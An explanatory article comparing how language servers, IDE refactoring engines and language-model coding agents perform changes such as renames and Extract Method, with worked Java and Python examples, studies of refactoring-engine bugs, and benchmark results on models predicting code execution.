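# How language models understand codebases, and which changes they make reliably compared with language servers and IDE refactoring tools

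## What language servers, IDEs and coding agents each work with

A codebase is the full set of source files from which a team builds a program, and it can contain thousands of files. Much of the work on it consists of small changes that affect many files. When someone renames a function, splits a long one in two or moves a class to another folder, every file that refers to the changed code has to be updated. Since the 1990s, developers have had programs that make such changes by rule. Most developers use them in an integrated development environment (IDE), an application that combines a code editor with a compiler, a debugger and tools for navigating the code. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do the same work by reading the code as text, searching it, editing it and running the tests.

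Many developers can use both language models and rule-based tools. Which changes to a codebase can they trust to a model, which should they leave to the rule-based tools, and when does a model that uses those tools do better than either alone?

### One rename in an invented project

Take an invented Java project that sends out bills. Java code consists of classes, and programmers call a function that belongs to a class a method. The class `Invoice` has a method `total()`, and a developer wants to rename it `amountDue()`. A few lines of the project look like this:

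```java
class Invoice {
    // total() includes sales tax.
    long total() { return net() + tax(); }
}

long owed = invoice.total();
long basket = cart.total();
```

The word "total" occurs 14 times in the project. One occurrence is the declaration, the line that defines the method. Another is an override, where a subclass (a more specialised kind of invoice) replaces the method with its own version. Six are calls. One is in the comment above the method, and one is in an HTML template for a web page, where a library looks the method up by name while the program runs. The other four belong to `Cart`, an unrelated class that has its own `total()` because it implements an interface (a list of methods that a class must provide) from an outside library.

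So the rename needs ten edits, and the four `Cart` lines must stay as they are.

### From text to symbols

On disk, all of this is source text, characters in files. Text search, which programmers usually call grep after the Unix command, returns every line that contains a given string. Here it returns all 14 without distinguishing the invoices from the carts.

A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which records grammatical structure, such as a class that contains a method that contains a return statement. Microsoft's *Work with syntax* explains that the trees in its compiler tools for C# and Visual Basic keep every character of the file, including spaces and comments. Even a file with syntax errors gets a full tree, in which the parser marks missing or skipped pieces. Comments are treated as "trivia", text that is attached to a neighbouring word or bracket and has no place of its own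 in the structure. A tool can move a comment along with the code, but the tree doesn't link the word "total" in the comment to the method that the comment describes.

A syntax tree also doesn't show which `total()` a call refers to. For that, a tool needs symbols, which are named program elements as the language's rules identify them. `Invoice.total()` and `Cart.total()` are two different symbols even though the methods have the same name. Microsoft's *Work with semantics* explains that a bare name may refer to a type, a field, a method or a local variable, and that working out which one often takes a deep knowledge of the language's rules. The compiler therefore combines the source files, build options and compiled libraries and creates a symbol for every element in them. This includes libraries with no source code, so the interface that `Cart` implements has a symbol even though a search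 of the project's files wouldn't find its definition.

A reference is a place in the code that the language's rules tie to a symbol, and resolving a reference means finding the symbol's declaration. JetBrains, the company behind the IDE IntelliJ IDEA, gives an example in *PSI References*, part of its guide for plug-in developers. A one-line Java method takes a parameter, `String message`, and prints it with `System.out.println(message)`. The method contains five references: `String`, `System`, `out`, `println` and the second `message`. The first `message` is a declaration because it introduces the name. Finding everything that uses a declaration is a separate search, which editors offer as "find references" or "find usages". Renaming depends on both resolution and this search. JetBrains' *References and Resolve* lists resolution as a prerequisite for finding usages, for the rename command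 and for code completion.

JetBrains warns plug-in authors that resolution can fail. A reference in code that does not compile may have no target. In JavaScript, where a variable can hold any kind of value, the IDE sometimes finds several candidate methods and cannot choose between them. IDEs can also link text that the language itself does not treat as a reference. In the Java expression `new File("foo.txt")`, the part in quotation marks is an ordinary string, but IntelliJ IDEA links it to the file of that name because someone has added a rule for that library call. Plug-ins can attach such links to strings and comments, and often do so in XML or JSON files. An IDE will therefore find the mention of `total()` in the HTML template only if someone has written a rule for that template library, which nobody has done in the example.

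Type checking is the compiler's test, before the program runs, that every operation receives a kind of value it accepts. It also resolves many names. For example, `invoice.total()` refers to the method in `Invoice` because the variable `invoice` has that type. A call graph maps which function calls which, with a node for each function and an arrow for each call. A graph recorded from a single run is exact for that run but covers no other. A graph computed from the code can cover every possible run, but no algorithm can do this exactly in general, so such graphs usually include some arrows that no real run would follow. If a subclass overrides `total()`, a call on a variable of type `Invoice` may run either version, depending on the object at run time, so a cautious graph includes both arrows.

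### What a language server adds

*Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) gives the standard definition of refactoring: a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Common examples are renaming, extracting part of a function into a new one and moving a class. The refactoring engine is the part of an IDE that computes the edits. Before editing, it checks preconditions, which must hold for the result to compile and behave as before. For the rename in the example, one precondition is that `Invoice` does not already have an `amountDue()` method.

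Building this analysis separately for every pairing of editor and programming language is a lot of work. A language server avoids the repetition by analysing the codebase in its own process and responding to editors' requests about symbols, references, errors and refactorings. The Language Server Protocol (LSP), which Microsoft, Red Hat and Codenvy announced as a shared standard in 2016, fixes the format of those requests and responses. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* shows a complete "go to definition" exchange in a C++ project. The editor sends the name of the open file, `use.cpp`, and the cursor position, line 3, character 12. The server returns the name of another file, `provide.cpp`, and a range on line 0, characters 4 to 11.

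The client and the language server exchange only file names and positions, not syntax trees or symbols. Microsoft counts this as one reason for the protocol's success, since a cursor position is far easier to standardise than a syntax tree for every language. Any program that can supply a file name and a position, including a coding agent, can therefore query a language server. But each server announces which requests it supports, and some do not support renaming.

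### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and execute code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The agent program combines the user's request with its own instructions into a prompt, and software converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a call, the agent program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools.

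The prompt grows with every round, up to the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may exhaust the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. A language server analyses a whole project and keeps the result, whereas a model works from what it learned in training and the pieces of the project that the loop has fetched and not yet condensed.

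Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying. In its example of a user asking for a fix to failing tests, the model runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, opens and edits them, and runs the tests again. A rename command relies on its preconditions and does not run the program to check the result.

Some coding agents can also use language servers. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a language-server tool that jumps to definitions, finds references and reports type errors after each edit. It stays inactive until the user installs a plug-in for the language, and without one the agent relies on text search. According to Kiro's *Code intelligence*, the Amazon coding agent has built-in search over syntax trees for 18 languages but needs a language server to find references, go to a definition or rename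 a symbol.

### Three senses of understanding a codebase

"Understanding a codebase" is a vague phrase without a test for it. When the goal is to change code, it can mean resolving structure, predicting behaviour or recovering intent, and a tool may be good at one of these and poor at another.

Resolving structure means working out what each name refers to, such as whether `cart.total()` on the last line of the snippet calls the method that the developer is renaming. The language's rules determine the answer, so a tester can check any other tool's results against the compiler's list of references. That list misses references inside strings, as in the HTML template.

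Predicting behaviour means saying what happens when the code runs. Suppose the developer renames the `total` method but forgets to update the template. The project still compiles, but when a customer opens an invoice, the library looks for `total`, doesn't find it, and the page fails. Such predictions are the simplest to check, because the tester can run the program and compare the result with the prediction.

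Intent, meaning the purpose and scope that the developer has in mind beyond what the code states, is harder to score. The figure of ten edits already assumes that the developer wants the comment to keep up with the code. A developer who also wanted `InvoiceSummary.sum()` renamed to match would need more than ten, and searching for "total" would not identify the extra ones. A tester can compare a tool's edits with those the developer actually made, or with a written statement of what the request covered, though two sensible developers may disagree about the scope. An IDE avoids the problem because the user picks the method and types the new name, whereas a model that receives the request as an English sentence has to work out the scope.

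### Precision, recall and F1

To compare tools on a change like this one, researchers count. Precision is the share of the places picked that were right. Recall is the share of the right places that the tool picked. In symbols, if *E* is the set of edits the tool made and *N* the set of edits the change needed, then

precision = |*E* ∩ *N*| / |*E*|  and  recall = |*E* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|.

One crude way to do the rename is to edit only the declaration, the override and every call that resolves to them. Another is to replace the word "total" everywhere.

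| Where "total" occurs | Occurrences | Edits needed | Resolved references only | Replace everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of `Invoice.total()` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Override in the subclass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Comment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HTML template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `Cart.total()` | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **All** | 14 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Precision | | | 1.00 | 0.71 |
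| Recall | | | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | | | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The resolving tool makes 8 edits, all correct, for a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 8/10. Replacement makes 14 edits, 10 of them correct, for a precision of 10/14 and a recall of 10/10.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool scores well only if both are high. A tool that edited only the declaration, one of ten places that needed changing, would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 0.55.

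The two methods in the table have similar F1 scores, but their results would be very different for a developer. Replacement has renamed the method in `Cart`, so `Cart` no longer provides the `total()` that its interface requires and the project stops compiling, which is a serious but obvious failure. The resolving tool leaves a project that compiles but has a web page that breaks when somebody opens it. F1 also gives every missed place the same weight. A tool that missed only the comment and a tool that missed only the template would both score 0.95, although only missing the template would break anything.

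Both methods in the table are mechanical, so they always make the same edits to the same project. A coding agent might search for the word, read all 14 lines and make exactly the ten edits, or it might mistake one `Cart` line for an invoice and miss the template. Its score on this rename can vary between attempts, so one success is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

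## How language servers and IDEs carry out a refactoring, and where they fail

*An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a refactoring workflow shared by the Java IDEs Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. The engine identifies the code element to change and checks that the refactoring applies to it. It then collects any further input from the developer, such as a new name, checks the remaining preconditions and computes the edits. If the developer goes back from a preview of the edits to change something, the engine can repeat the steps from the input onwards.

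### From the cursor to a list of edits

A language server does much of the work for a rename in advance. When a developer opens the billing project, the server parses each file and binds each name to a symbol. For `invoice.total()`, it takes the variable's declared type, `Invoice`, and searches that class and its superclasses for a method `total` without parameters. Many servers store the results in an index of the places that refer to each symbol, so they don't have to reread every file for each request. Until the index is complete, a server may return only some of the references.

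Before a rename, the editor can send the server a `textDocument/prepareRename` request. The server can use this request to reject a rename that makes no sense, according to *Rename*, a documentation page for pygls, a Python toolkit for building language servers. If the cursor is on the keyword `return`, for instance, there is no symbol to rename, and Go's language server may return an empty result without an error message.

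The rename itself is a second request, `textDocument/rename`. The Language Server Protocol writes its messages in JSON-RPC, a text format in which one program calls a function in another. For the billing project, the editor would send this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "textDocument/rename",
  "params": {
    "textDocument": { "uri": "file:///billing/Invoice.java" },
    "position": { "line": 2, "character": 10 },
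    "newName": "amountDue"
  }
}
```

Line and character numbers start at zero, so the position falls inside the word `total` where the class declares the method. The server uses this position to identify the method as `Invoice.total()`. ls-types, a Rust library that reproduces the protocol's data types, includes the rule that a server must return an error if the new name is invalid, such as `amount due`, which contains a space.

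If all goes well, the server replies with a `WorkspaceEdit`, which lists the text to replace in each file. Two of the replacements would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "changes": {
      "file:///billing/Invoice.java": [
        { "range": { "start": { "line": 2, "character": 9 },
                     "end":   { "line": 2, "character": 14 } },
          "newText": "amountDue" }
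      ],
      "file:///billing/Checkout.java": [
        { "range": { "start": { "line": 41, "character": 28 },
                     "end":   { "line": 41, "character": 33 } },
          "newText": "amountDue" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The full reply would contain eight replacements, for the declaration, the override and the six calls. The server only computes them, and the editor applies them to the files. The rename handler in TypeProf, a type analyser for Ruby, simply takes the file, position and new name, gets the matching ranges from the analyser, groups them by file and sends them back. A reply can also include operations on files and folders. For example, Go's server can add an instruction to rename a folder.

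The protocol specifies only the format of these messages, so a server that analyzes the code poorly can still send a valid reply. The example server in the pygls documentation renames a symbol by finding and replacing the word, though according to the documentation a real server must rename only symbols in the relevant scope.

### Clashes, overrides and shadowing

Checking that `Invoice` has no `amountDue()` yet is the easy part. Inheritance makes the other checks harder.

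One subclass of `Invoice` overrides `total()`. If the engine renamed only the method in `Invoice` to `amountDue()`, the subclass's `total()` would no longer override it. Calls to `amountDue()` on that kind of invoice would then run the general version and could return a different sum, so the engine has to rename both methods together. It also has to check whether a subclass already has an unrelated `amountDue()`, which would accidentally override the renamed method.

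*Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (Brinksma, Wernsen and colleagues, 2024) shows how Move Method, which transfers a method from one class to another, can accidentally change which code runs. In its example, the destination class has a subclass with a method of the same name and parameters. After the move, calling the method on a variable of the destination type may run the subclass's version instead. At least one version of Eclipse did not account for this problem.

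If the developer had tried to rename `Cart.total()`, the engine would have found that the method implements an interface from an outside library. The engine can't edit that library, so it would have had to refuse the rename or at least warn the developer.

A name can also clash without any inheritance. In this invented class, a field stores a fixed fee:

```java
class Fee {
    long value = 5;
    long addTo(long amount) { return amount + value; }
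}
```

If the developer renames the field `value` to `amount`, replacing the word at each reference gives `return amount + amount`, which compiles. But inside `addTo`, `amount` refers to the parameter, which hides ("shadows") the field of the same name, so `addTo(100)` now returns 200 instead of 105. A correct engine writes `this.amount` where the code refers to the field, or rejects the rename.

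### Extract Method and the flow of data

Extract Method turns a group of selected lines into a new method and puts a call in their place. The engine has to work out which values the new method receives and which one it returns. In this example, the developer has selected the two lines with comments:

```java
long amountToCharge(Invoice invoice, long percentOff) {
    long owed = invoice.total();
    long discount = owed * percentOff / 100;   // selected
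    long due = owed - discount;                // selected
    return due + shippingFee;
}
```

To decide, the engine traces where each variable gets its value and where the program reads it.

| Variable | Gets its value | Program reads it | Role in the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `owed` | before the selection | in the selection | parameter |
| `percentOff` | before the selection | in the selection | parameter |
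| `discount` | in the selection | in the selection only | local variable |
| `due` | in the selection | after the selection | return value |

The result is:

```java
long amountToCharge(Invoice invoice, long percentOff) {
    long owed = invoice.total();
    long due = applyDiscount(owed, percentOff);
    return due + shippingFee;
}

private long applyDiscount(long owed, long percentOff) {
    long discount = owed * percentOff / 100;
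    long due = owed - discount;
    return due;
}
```

Conditional assignments make it harder to work out which parameters an extracted method needs. If the selection is `if (vip) fee = 0;` and a later line reads `fee`, the new method has to return `fee`. It also needs `fee` as a parameter, because the old value is kept when the customer is not a VIP. An engine that only looked for reads inside the selection would miss this parameter, because the selected line never reads `fee`.

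Some selections can't be extracted correctly in this simple form. If a later line also printed `discount`, the new method would have to return two values, and a Java method can return only one. The engine can refuse, or wrap both values in a new object. A `break` that ends a loop outside the selection also prevents a simple extraction, because the new method would contain no loop to end. A selection that cuts a statement in half can't be extracted either. Some refusals are bugs. Wang and colleagues describe a report that IntelliJ IDEA's Extract Method did not work when the selection ended with a comment.

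They also show what happens when the flow analysis itself is wrong. In one IntelliJ IDEA bug, a method sets `a` to 1 and prints it in both branches of an `if (true) ... else ...` statement. When a developer extracted the line in the `else` branch, IntelliJ IDEA skipped that branch while tracing the variables because it can never run. It found no inputs, so it created a method without parameters that tries to print `a`, which doesn't compile. A similar bug left out a parameter when the selected code was inside a lambda expression, a short function that a program can pass as a value.

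### What the guarantee covers

If its preconditions are complete, an engine can guarantee that it will update every reference it has resolved in the code it has loaded, without changing that code's behaviour. A rename can still break something that depends on a reference the engine did not resolve or a file it did not load. The table shows where the old name could remain in a somewhat larger version of the billing project.

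| Where the old name remains | Example | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| Template | an HTML page that contains `invoice.total` | when a customer opens the page |
| Reflection, where a program finds a method by its name at run time | `Invoice.class.getMethod("total")` | when that line runs |
| Comment | "total() includes sales tax" | when somebody reads it, perhaps never |
| Generated code | a file that the build rewrites from a description containing `total` | at the next build |
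| Another repository | a reporting program that uses the billing code as a library | when its owners install the new version |

Some IDEs, including IntelliJ IDEA, can also search comments, strings and other files for the old name as plain text during a rename. In the billing project, that search would find the comment and the template, so the rename could reach all ten places. But the search only compares characters, so if a template for the shop's basket page contained `cart.total`, it would list that line too, and the developer would have to exclude it.

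Python variables can hold any kind of object, so ordinary code often lacks the declared type that a refactoring engine would use to resolve `invoice.total()` in Java. The function `def charge(x): return x.total()` works for any object with a `total` method, a style that programmers call duck typing. If the program passes both invoices and carts to `charge`, an engine that renames only the method in `Invoice` cannot handle this call correctly, because the old name fails for invoices and the new name fails for carts.

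*Bugs in the Shadows* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a renaming failure in Rope, a refactoring library for Python. In the example, a class `Mark` defines `__lt__`, the method that Python runs when a program compares two objects with `<`. Rope renamed the method to `compare` as requested, and the expression `mark1 < mark2` then failed at run time. A text search for `__lt__` would not have found that expression either, because the old name doesn't appear in it.

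### When a precondition is missing or too strict

An engine can also change behaviour inside the code it has loaded if its authors overlooked a case. Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs*, give an example from Eclipse's Push Down Method, which moves a method from a class into its subclass. This is the essential part of the program:

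```java
class A { int k() { return 10; } }

class B extends A {
    int k() { return 20; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }
}

class C extends B { }
```

A program that prints `new C().m()` prints 10. `C` inherits `m()` from `B`, where `super.k()` means the version of `k()` in `B`'s superclass, `A`. Eclipse moved `m()` into `C` and left its body unchanged:

```java
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 20; }
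}

class C extends B {
    int m() { return super.k(); }
}
```

After the move, `super` refers to `B`, so the program still compiles but prints 20. Java has no syntax to skip the version in `B` and call `A.k()` from `C`, so the simplest fix would have been a precondition that blocked the move.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe a bug in IntelliJ IDEA's Extract Method. The following method has the same structure as theirs, with new names. A condition guards an array access:

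```java
void printFirst() {
    String[] names = {};
    boolean hasNames = false;
    if (hasNames) {
        System.out.println(names[0]);
    } else {
        System.out.println("nobody");
    }
}
```

The array is empty, but `hasNames` is false, so the program never reads `names[0]` and prints "nobody". The developer extracts the `if` statement with an option called "Fold parameters", and the engine passes the expression `names[0]` to the new method instead of the array:

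```java
void printFirst() {
    String[] names = {};
    boolean hasNames = false;
    show(hasNames, names[0]);
}

void show(boolean hasNames, String first) {
    if (hasNames) {
        System.out.println(first);
    } else {
        System.out.println("nobody");
    }
}
```

Java evaluates all arguments before it enters a method, so the program now reads `names[0]` before it tests `hasNames`. It stops with an error because the array is empty. Even experienced IntelliJ IDEA developers did not understand the fault from the first bug report.

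Vendors don't always agree that such a change is a bug. Wang and colleagues tested a command that stores an expression in a new variable. Their program printed `foo("hello")` four times, and each call advanced a counter, so the output ran from "hello:1" to "hello:4". IntelliJ IDEA replaced all four calls with one variable, and the program printed "hello:1" four times. Eclipse's developers had already fixed the same fault by checking whether the expression changes anything when it runs. IntelliJ IDEA's developers declined to do the same, writing that when a user chooses to replace all occurrences, "it is the user's responsibility to decide whether it is safe or not".

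Preconditions can also be so strict that an engine refuses a correct change. In a case that Gheyi and colleagues took from Eclipse's bug tracker, two classes for querying different database versions had the same `doQuery` method, and a developer wanted to move it into their shared superclass. Eclipse warned that the method would lose access to `createQuery`, which it calls, although the superclass already declared `createQuery`. Eclipse's developers later fixed this.

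Brinksma and colleagues also criticise Eclipse for refusing to move a method to a different class when the method overrides one in a superclass. The only explanation in Eclipse's message is that it cannot update the calls because the method "is used polymorphically". The engine could leave a short method in the old place that forwards each call to the moved method. After such a refusal, a developer has to make the change by hand, without any of the engine's checks.

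### How often engines fail

Wang and colleagues collected 1,651 reports of fixed bugs from the trackers of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. They read the reports, removed duplicates, and were left with 518 bugs in refactoring engines, each with a program that triggers it.

| What went wrong | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The refactored code does not compile | 242 | 46.7% |
| The engine crashes | 106 | 20.5% |
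| The code compiles but behaves differently | 66 | 12.7% |
| Other, such as wrong warnings, lost comments or incomplete edits | 104 | 20.1% |

About two-thirds of the bugs are therefore compile errors or crashes, which a developer notices quickly. The true share of silent behaviour changes is probably higher than reported, because people can only report the bugs they notice.

Extract commands accounted for 149 bugs, inlining (which replaces a call with the body of the method) for 88, moves for 80 and renames for 49. These counts partly reflect how often developers use each command, so they don't show how likely each command is to fail. The researchers could identify the cause of 326 of the bugs from their fixes. In 165 of these, the engine rewrote the code incorrectly, in 62 it checked the wrong preconditions, and in 51 it traced control or data flow incorrectly. Of all the bugs, 97.1% appeared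 with the default options.

The researchers then checked whether bugs from each engine also occurred in the other two, using the versions current in 2024 and the ten most error-prone refactorings that all three engines support. They found 130 bugs that nobody had reported for those engines, 83 in NetBeans, 34 in IntelliJ IDEA and 13 in Eclipse. By the time of the paper they had submitted 21, of which developers had fixed seven and confirmed three more. In *Cross-Refactoring-Type Test Program Migration for Refactoring Engines*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose another way to reuse old reports. Their tool, EngineTest, uses a language model and bug reports about other types of refactoring to test a given type.

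None of these counts gives a failure rate, because that requires the number of attempts. *Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects* (2013) reports one for Eclipse, measured by applying refactorings at many places in five Java and three C programs. The engine failed on 1.4% of the Java tasks and 7.5% of the C tasks. A task counted as a failure if the engine reported an error or the result didn't compile, so the rates leave out refactorings that compiled but changed the program's behaviour. Only five of the 77 Java bugs behind these failures involved renaming. In C, 24 of the 43 bugs involved extracting functions. The figures are old, but I know of no newer rate measured in the same way.

 

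Oliveira and colleagues applied Rope's Python refactorings 1,152 times to TextBlob, a language-processing library of about 3,000 lines, and ran a type checker before and after each attempt. In 480 attempts, Rope's result contained new type errors. This was a stress test, and 316 of the failures came from deliberately choosing a Python keyword as the new name, which Rope accepted. Of the other 835 attempts, 164 failed, about one in five, often with names the researchers had picked because the project already used them. They traced the failures to 29 bugs. In some, Rope did not update the calls to a method it had renamed, or missed some implementations of an abstract method.

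A type checker can't find a change in behaviour that leaves the types intact. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026), a follow-up study, used a language model to look for such changes in 217 of the refactored programs from the same experiment. It found 13 more bugs, 12 of which developers accepted, according to the trackers. In one, a class called `WordList` extends Python's built-in list and has its own `extend` method, which converts each string to a `Word` object before storing it. Rope inlined that method and deleted it, but left a call to `extend` in place. The call then ran the built-in list's version, which stores plain strings, and the program produced no error.

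### Refactorings without a command

IDEs and language servers have no command for many of the changes developers make. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on refactoring, reports that existing refactoring engines do not support 61 of 100 identified refactoring types, citing *An Empirical Study of Software Refactorings in Real-World Open-Source Java Projects* (Nyirongo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Because this is a count of types, the share of refactorings developers carry out that engines don't support may differ from 61%.

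An IDE's refactoring command may cover only part of the job. *The Untold Story of Code Refactoring Customizations in Practice* examined 1,162 refactorings from 13 projects. In 80.77% of the Move Method cases, developers made further changes along with the standard ones, and popular IDEs did not fully support most of these customization patterns.

Moving a single statement from one method to another is a common change that IDEs largely leave to the developer. In *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods*, Yasuhara and Hayashi (2026) describe an engine for it, built as an IntelliJ IDEA plug-in. They argue that such a move preserves behaviour if the code still compiles and each statement reads the same data as before, runs the same number of times, and has the same side effects in the same order. A side effect is a lasting change, such as printing a line or adding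 an item to a list.

The engine turns most of this into preconditions. For example, it moves a statement to the start of a called method only if the statement comes directly before the call. The project must also contain no other calls to that method, because the moved statement would run for those callers too. The engine then adds to the method any parameters the statement needs. If the statement uses a private field of its old class, the engine makes the field public, which lets the code compile but exposes the field to every other class.

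Yasuhara and Hayashi refined these rules on Mockito, a Java testing library. They applied every move that the preconditions allowed, studied the failures and added twenty rules. One forbids moving a statement with a `super` call into a different class. Eclipse's Push Down Method made this kind of move.

They then applied the engine to ten other Java projects, again trying every move it allowed. The code still compiled after 27,324 of the 28,587 moves. The rate ranged from 93.3% to 97.0%, depending on the direction of the move. In most of the larger groups of failures, the moved code could no longer reach a variable, method or class that it used, or a name clashed in the new location.

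Code that compiles after a refactoring may still behave differently. On one of the ten projects, Commons CLI, the researchers also ran the project's own tests after each move. Of 584 moves, 382 passed, with pass rates from 26.8% to 88.5% depending on the direction of the move. Of the 202 failures, 169 came from side effects, nearly all because the move changed their order. For example, if two statements add items to the same list and one moves past the other, the items end up in a different order.

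The engine doesn't check whether a move changes the order of side effects, and the plug-in doesn't yet warn developers that it may. Yasuhara and Hayashi left that judgement to developers because a complete check would also reject many harmless moves, such as those that only reorder log messages. Developers would not attempt many of the moves in the experiment, so the pass rates don't predict how often the plug-in would cause trouble in normal use.

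## How well models track what code does when it runs

Yasuhara and Hayashi's engine leaves developers to judge whether moving a statement reorders a program's side effects. To make that judgement, a developer has to work out what the code does when it runs. A list of references isn't enough for this, even in a program of four lines:

```python
a = [1]
b = a
b.append(2)
print(len(a))
```

The program prints 2. In Python, the second line makes `b` another name, or alias, for the list that `a` refers to, rather than copying the list. The third line adds an element to that list, so its length is 2 when the fourth line measures it through `a`. A language server that searches for references to `a` correctly returns lines 1, 2 and 4. It omits line 3, which changed the length, because `a` doesn't occur there.

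Small edits can change the output while the references to `a` stay the same. If the second line is `b = list(a)`, `b` is a copy and the program prints 1. If the third line is instead `b = b + [2]`, Python builds a new list and the program also prints 1, but `b += [2]` extends the existing list and the program prints 2.

In larger programs, a model also has to work out which branch a condition selects, how often a loop repeats, what a library function returns and which version of an overridden method a call reaches. Compiler researchers call such links between lines dependences. A line has a data dependence on an earlier line if it uses a value that the earlier line wrote, as line 4 does with line 3. It has a control dependence on a condition that decides whether it runs. If the third line were `if vip: b.append(2)`, the printed length would depend on `vip`, even though `vip` does not appear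 in the last line.

Without tools, a language model can't run code, so it generates an answer from the program's text, either immediately or after writing out steps such as "the list is now [1, 2]". Many recent models have a reasoning mode that generates such steps first.

### The prediction tasks

CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark that many later studies build on, contains 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Given a function that adds "a" to the end of a string and the input "x9j", a model should predict the output "x9ja". Researchers get the correct answers for such tests by running the code and recording what happens. Later benchmarks added other tasks.

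| Task | The model receives | The model must give |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | code and an input | the result |
| Input prediction | code and a result | an input that produces it |
| Statement value | one statement and the values before it | the value after it |
| Loops and branches | a function and an input | loop values, or whether the program takes a branch |
| Aliasing | a function, an input and two pointers | whether both point to the same memory |
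| Checkpoint state | a program and an input | the values of chosen variables at a marked line |
| Call chain | a test and a pool of files | the files that the test runs through |

These tasks cover data and control dependence indirectly. A model that overlooks the effect of line 3 on `a` will give the wrong length.

Input prediction can have several correct answers. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, describe a program with the logic of this function, in which a given number of candle stubs makes one new candle:

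```python
def hours(candles, stubs_per_candle):
    burned = candles
    stubs = candles
    while stubs >= stubs_per_candle:
        burned += 1
        stubs = stubs - stubs_per_candle + 1
    return burned
```

The recorded run had the inputs 80 and 970 and the result 80, since 80 stubs are too few to make another candle. Four models instead predicted the inputs 54 and 3, which are also correct because the loop then runs 26 times and 54 + 26 is 80. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the code on each predicted input and compared the results.

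### Small functions and real projects

In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on functions from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java. They ran the projects, recorded the values at each statement and turned the records into about 4,500 questions. The strongest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. No model correctly predicted the result of a single Python statement more than half the time, and on single C statements both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini scored below 30%. On blocks of three statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 20% in Python and below 10% in C.

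The models had the most trouble with arithmetic and library calls, and adding the library's definitions to the prompt helped little. They did better on comparisons and assignments of constants. They also did fairly well on 49 questions about whether two C pointers were aliases. Roy and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate a line like `p=q` with aliasing. That association would be enough for `b = a` in the four-line program, but not for an alias created inside another function.

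Their scoring accepted only exact values, although developers often need less precision. Knowing a number's approximate range can be enough to find an input that triggers a bug. The models predicted such ranges more accurately than exact values, provided the prompt included a few worked examples.

Liu and colleagues measured how much harder real projects are than the usual benchmark programs, using 1,200 problems from four older benchmarks and from popular Python projects. They rated each problem on nine measures of complexity, such as nesting, library calls and dependencies between classes. A problem counted as complex if it was in the top quarter on at least six measures, and simple if it was in the bottom quarter on at least six. Every problem from the older benchmarks that made the final set was simple.

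They then gave 500 of the problems to five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Meta's Code World Model. Each model was tested in a stronger and a weaker version, which usually differed in how much reasoning they did. The table shows the average scores of all ten versions in December 2025. The loop and branch scores come from 200 of the problems.

| Task | Simple problems | Complex problems |
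|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Input prediction | 65.6% | 28.2% |
| Loop values | 41.1% | 20.2% |
| Branches | 71.5% | 22.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was best at predicting output, scoring 78.4% on simple problems and 44.4% on complex ones. Liu and colleagues left out the problems in between, so typical project code probably falls between the two groups. In the loop and branch tasks, a model also had to get every loop or branch in a problem right, which is harder when there are more of them. With partial credit, the branch scores were 75.7% on simple problems and 48.8% on complex ones.

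One wrong step can make a whole prediction wrong. In one failure, a function from a mathematics library received the value `nan` ("not a number"), and its first condition checked for it. Gemini 3 Pro treated `nan` as an ordinary finite number, so it incorrectly predicted that the program would skip the branch and got the result wrong. Failed predictions also tended to involve more methods calling one another than successful ones did.

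### Following calls across files

A developer who changes a shared function needs to know what happens in other files. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, tested whether models can work this out, using unit tests from 14 Python projects. They hid the expected value in a test and asked seven models to fill it in. One test, from a climate-modelling library, creates a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks the shape of its temperature data. To find the answer, `(90, 180, 1)`, a model has to follow the calls through several other files.

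In the main experiment, the prompt contained the files that the test had used when it ran. Even with these files, the best model, DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model from early 2025), answered only 69.1% of the questions correctly on its first attempt. For 80.3% of the questions, at least one of its five attempts was correct. When a text-based search chose the files instead, its first-attempt score was 58.5%.

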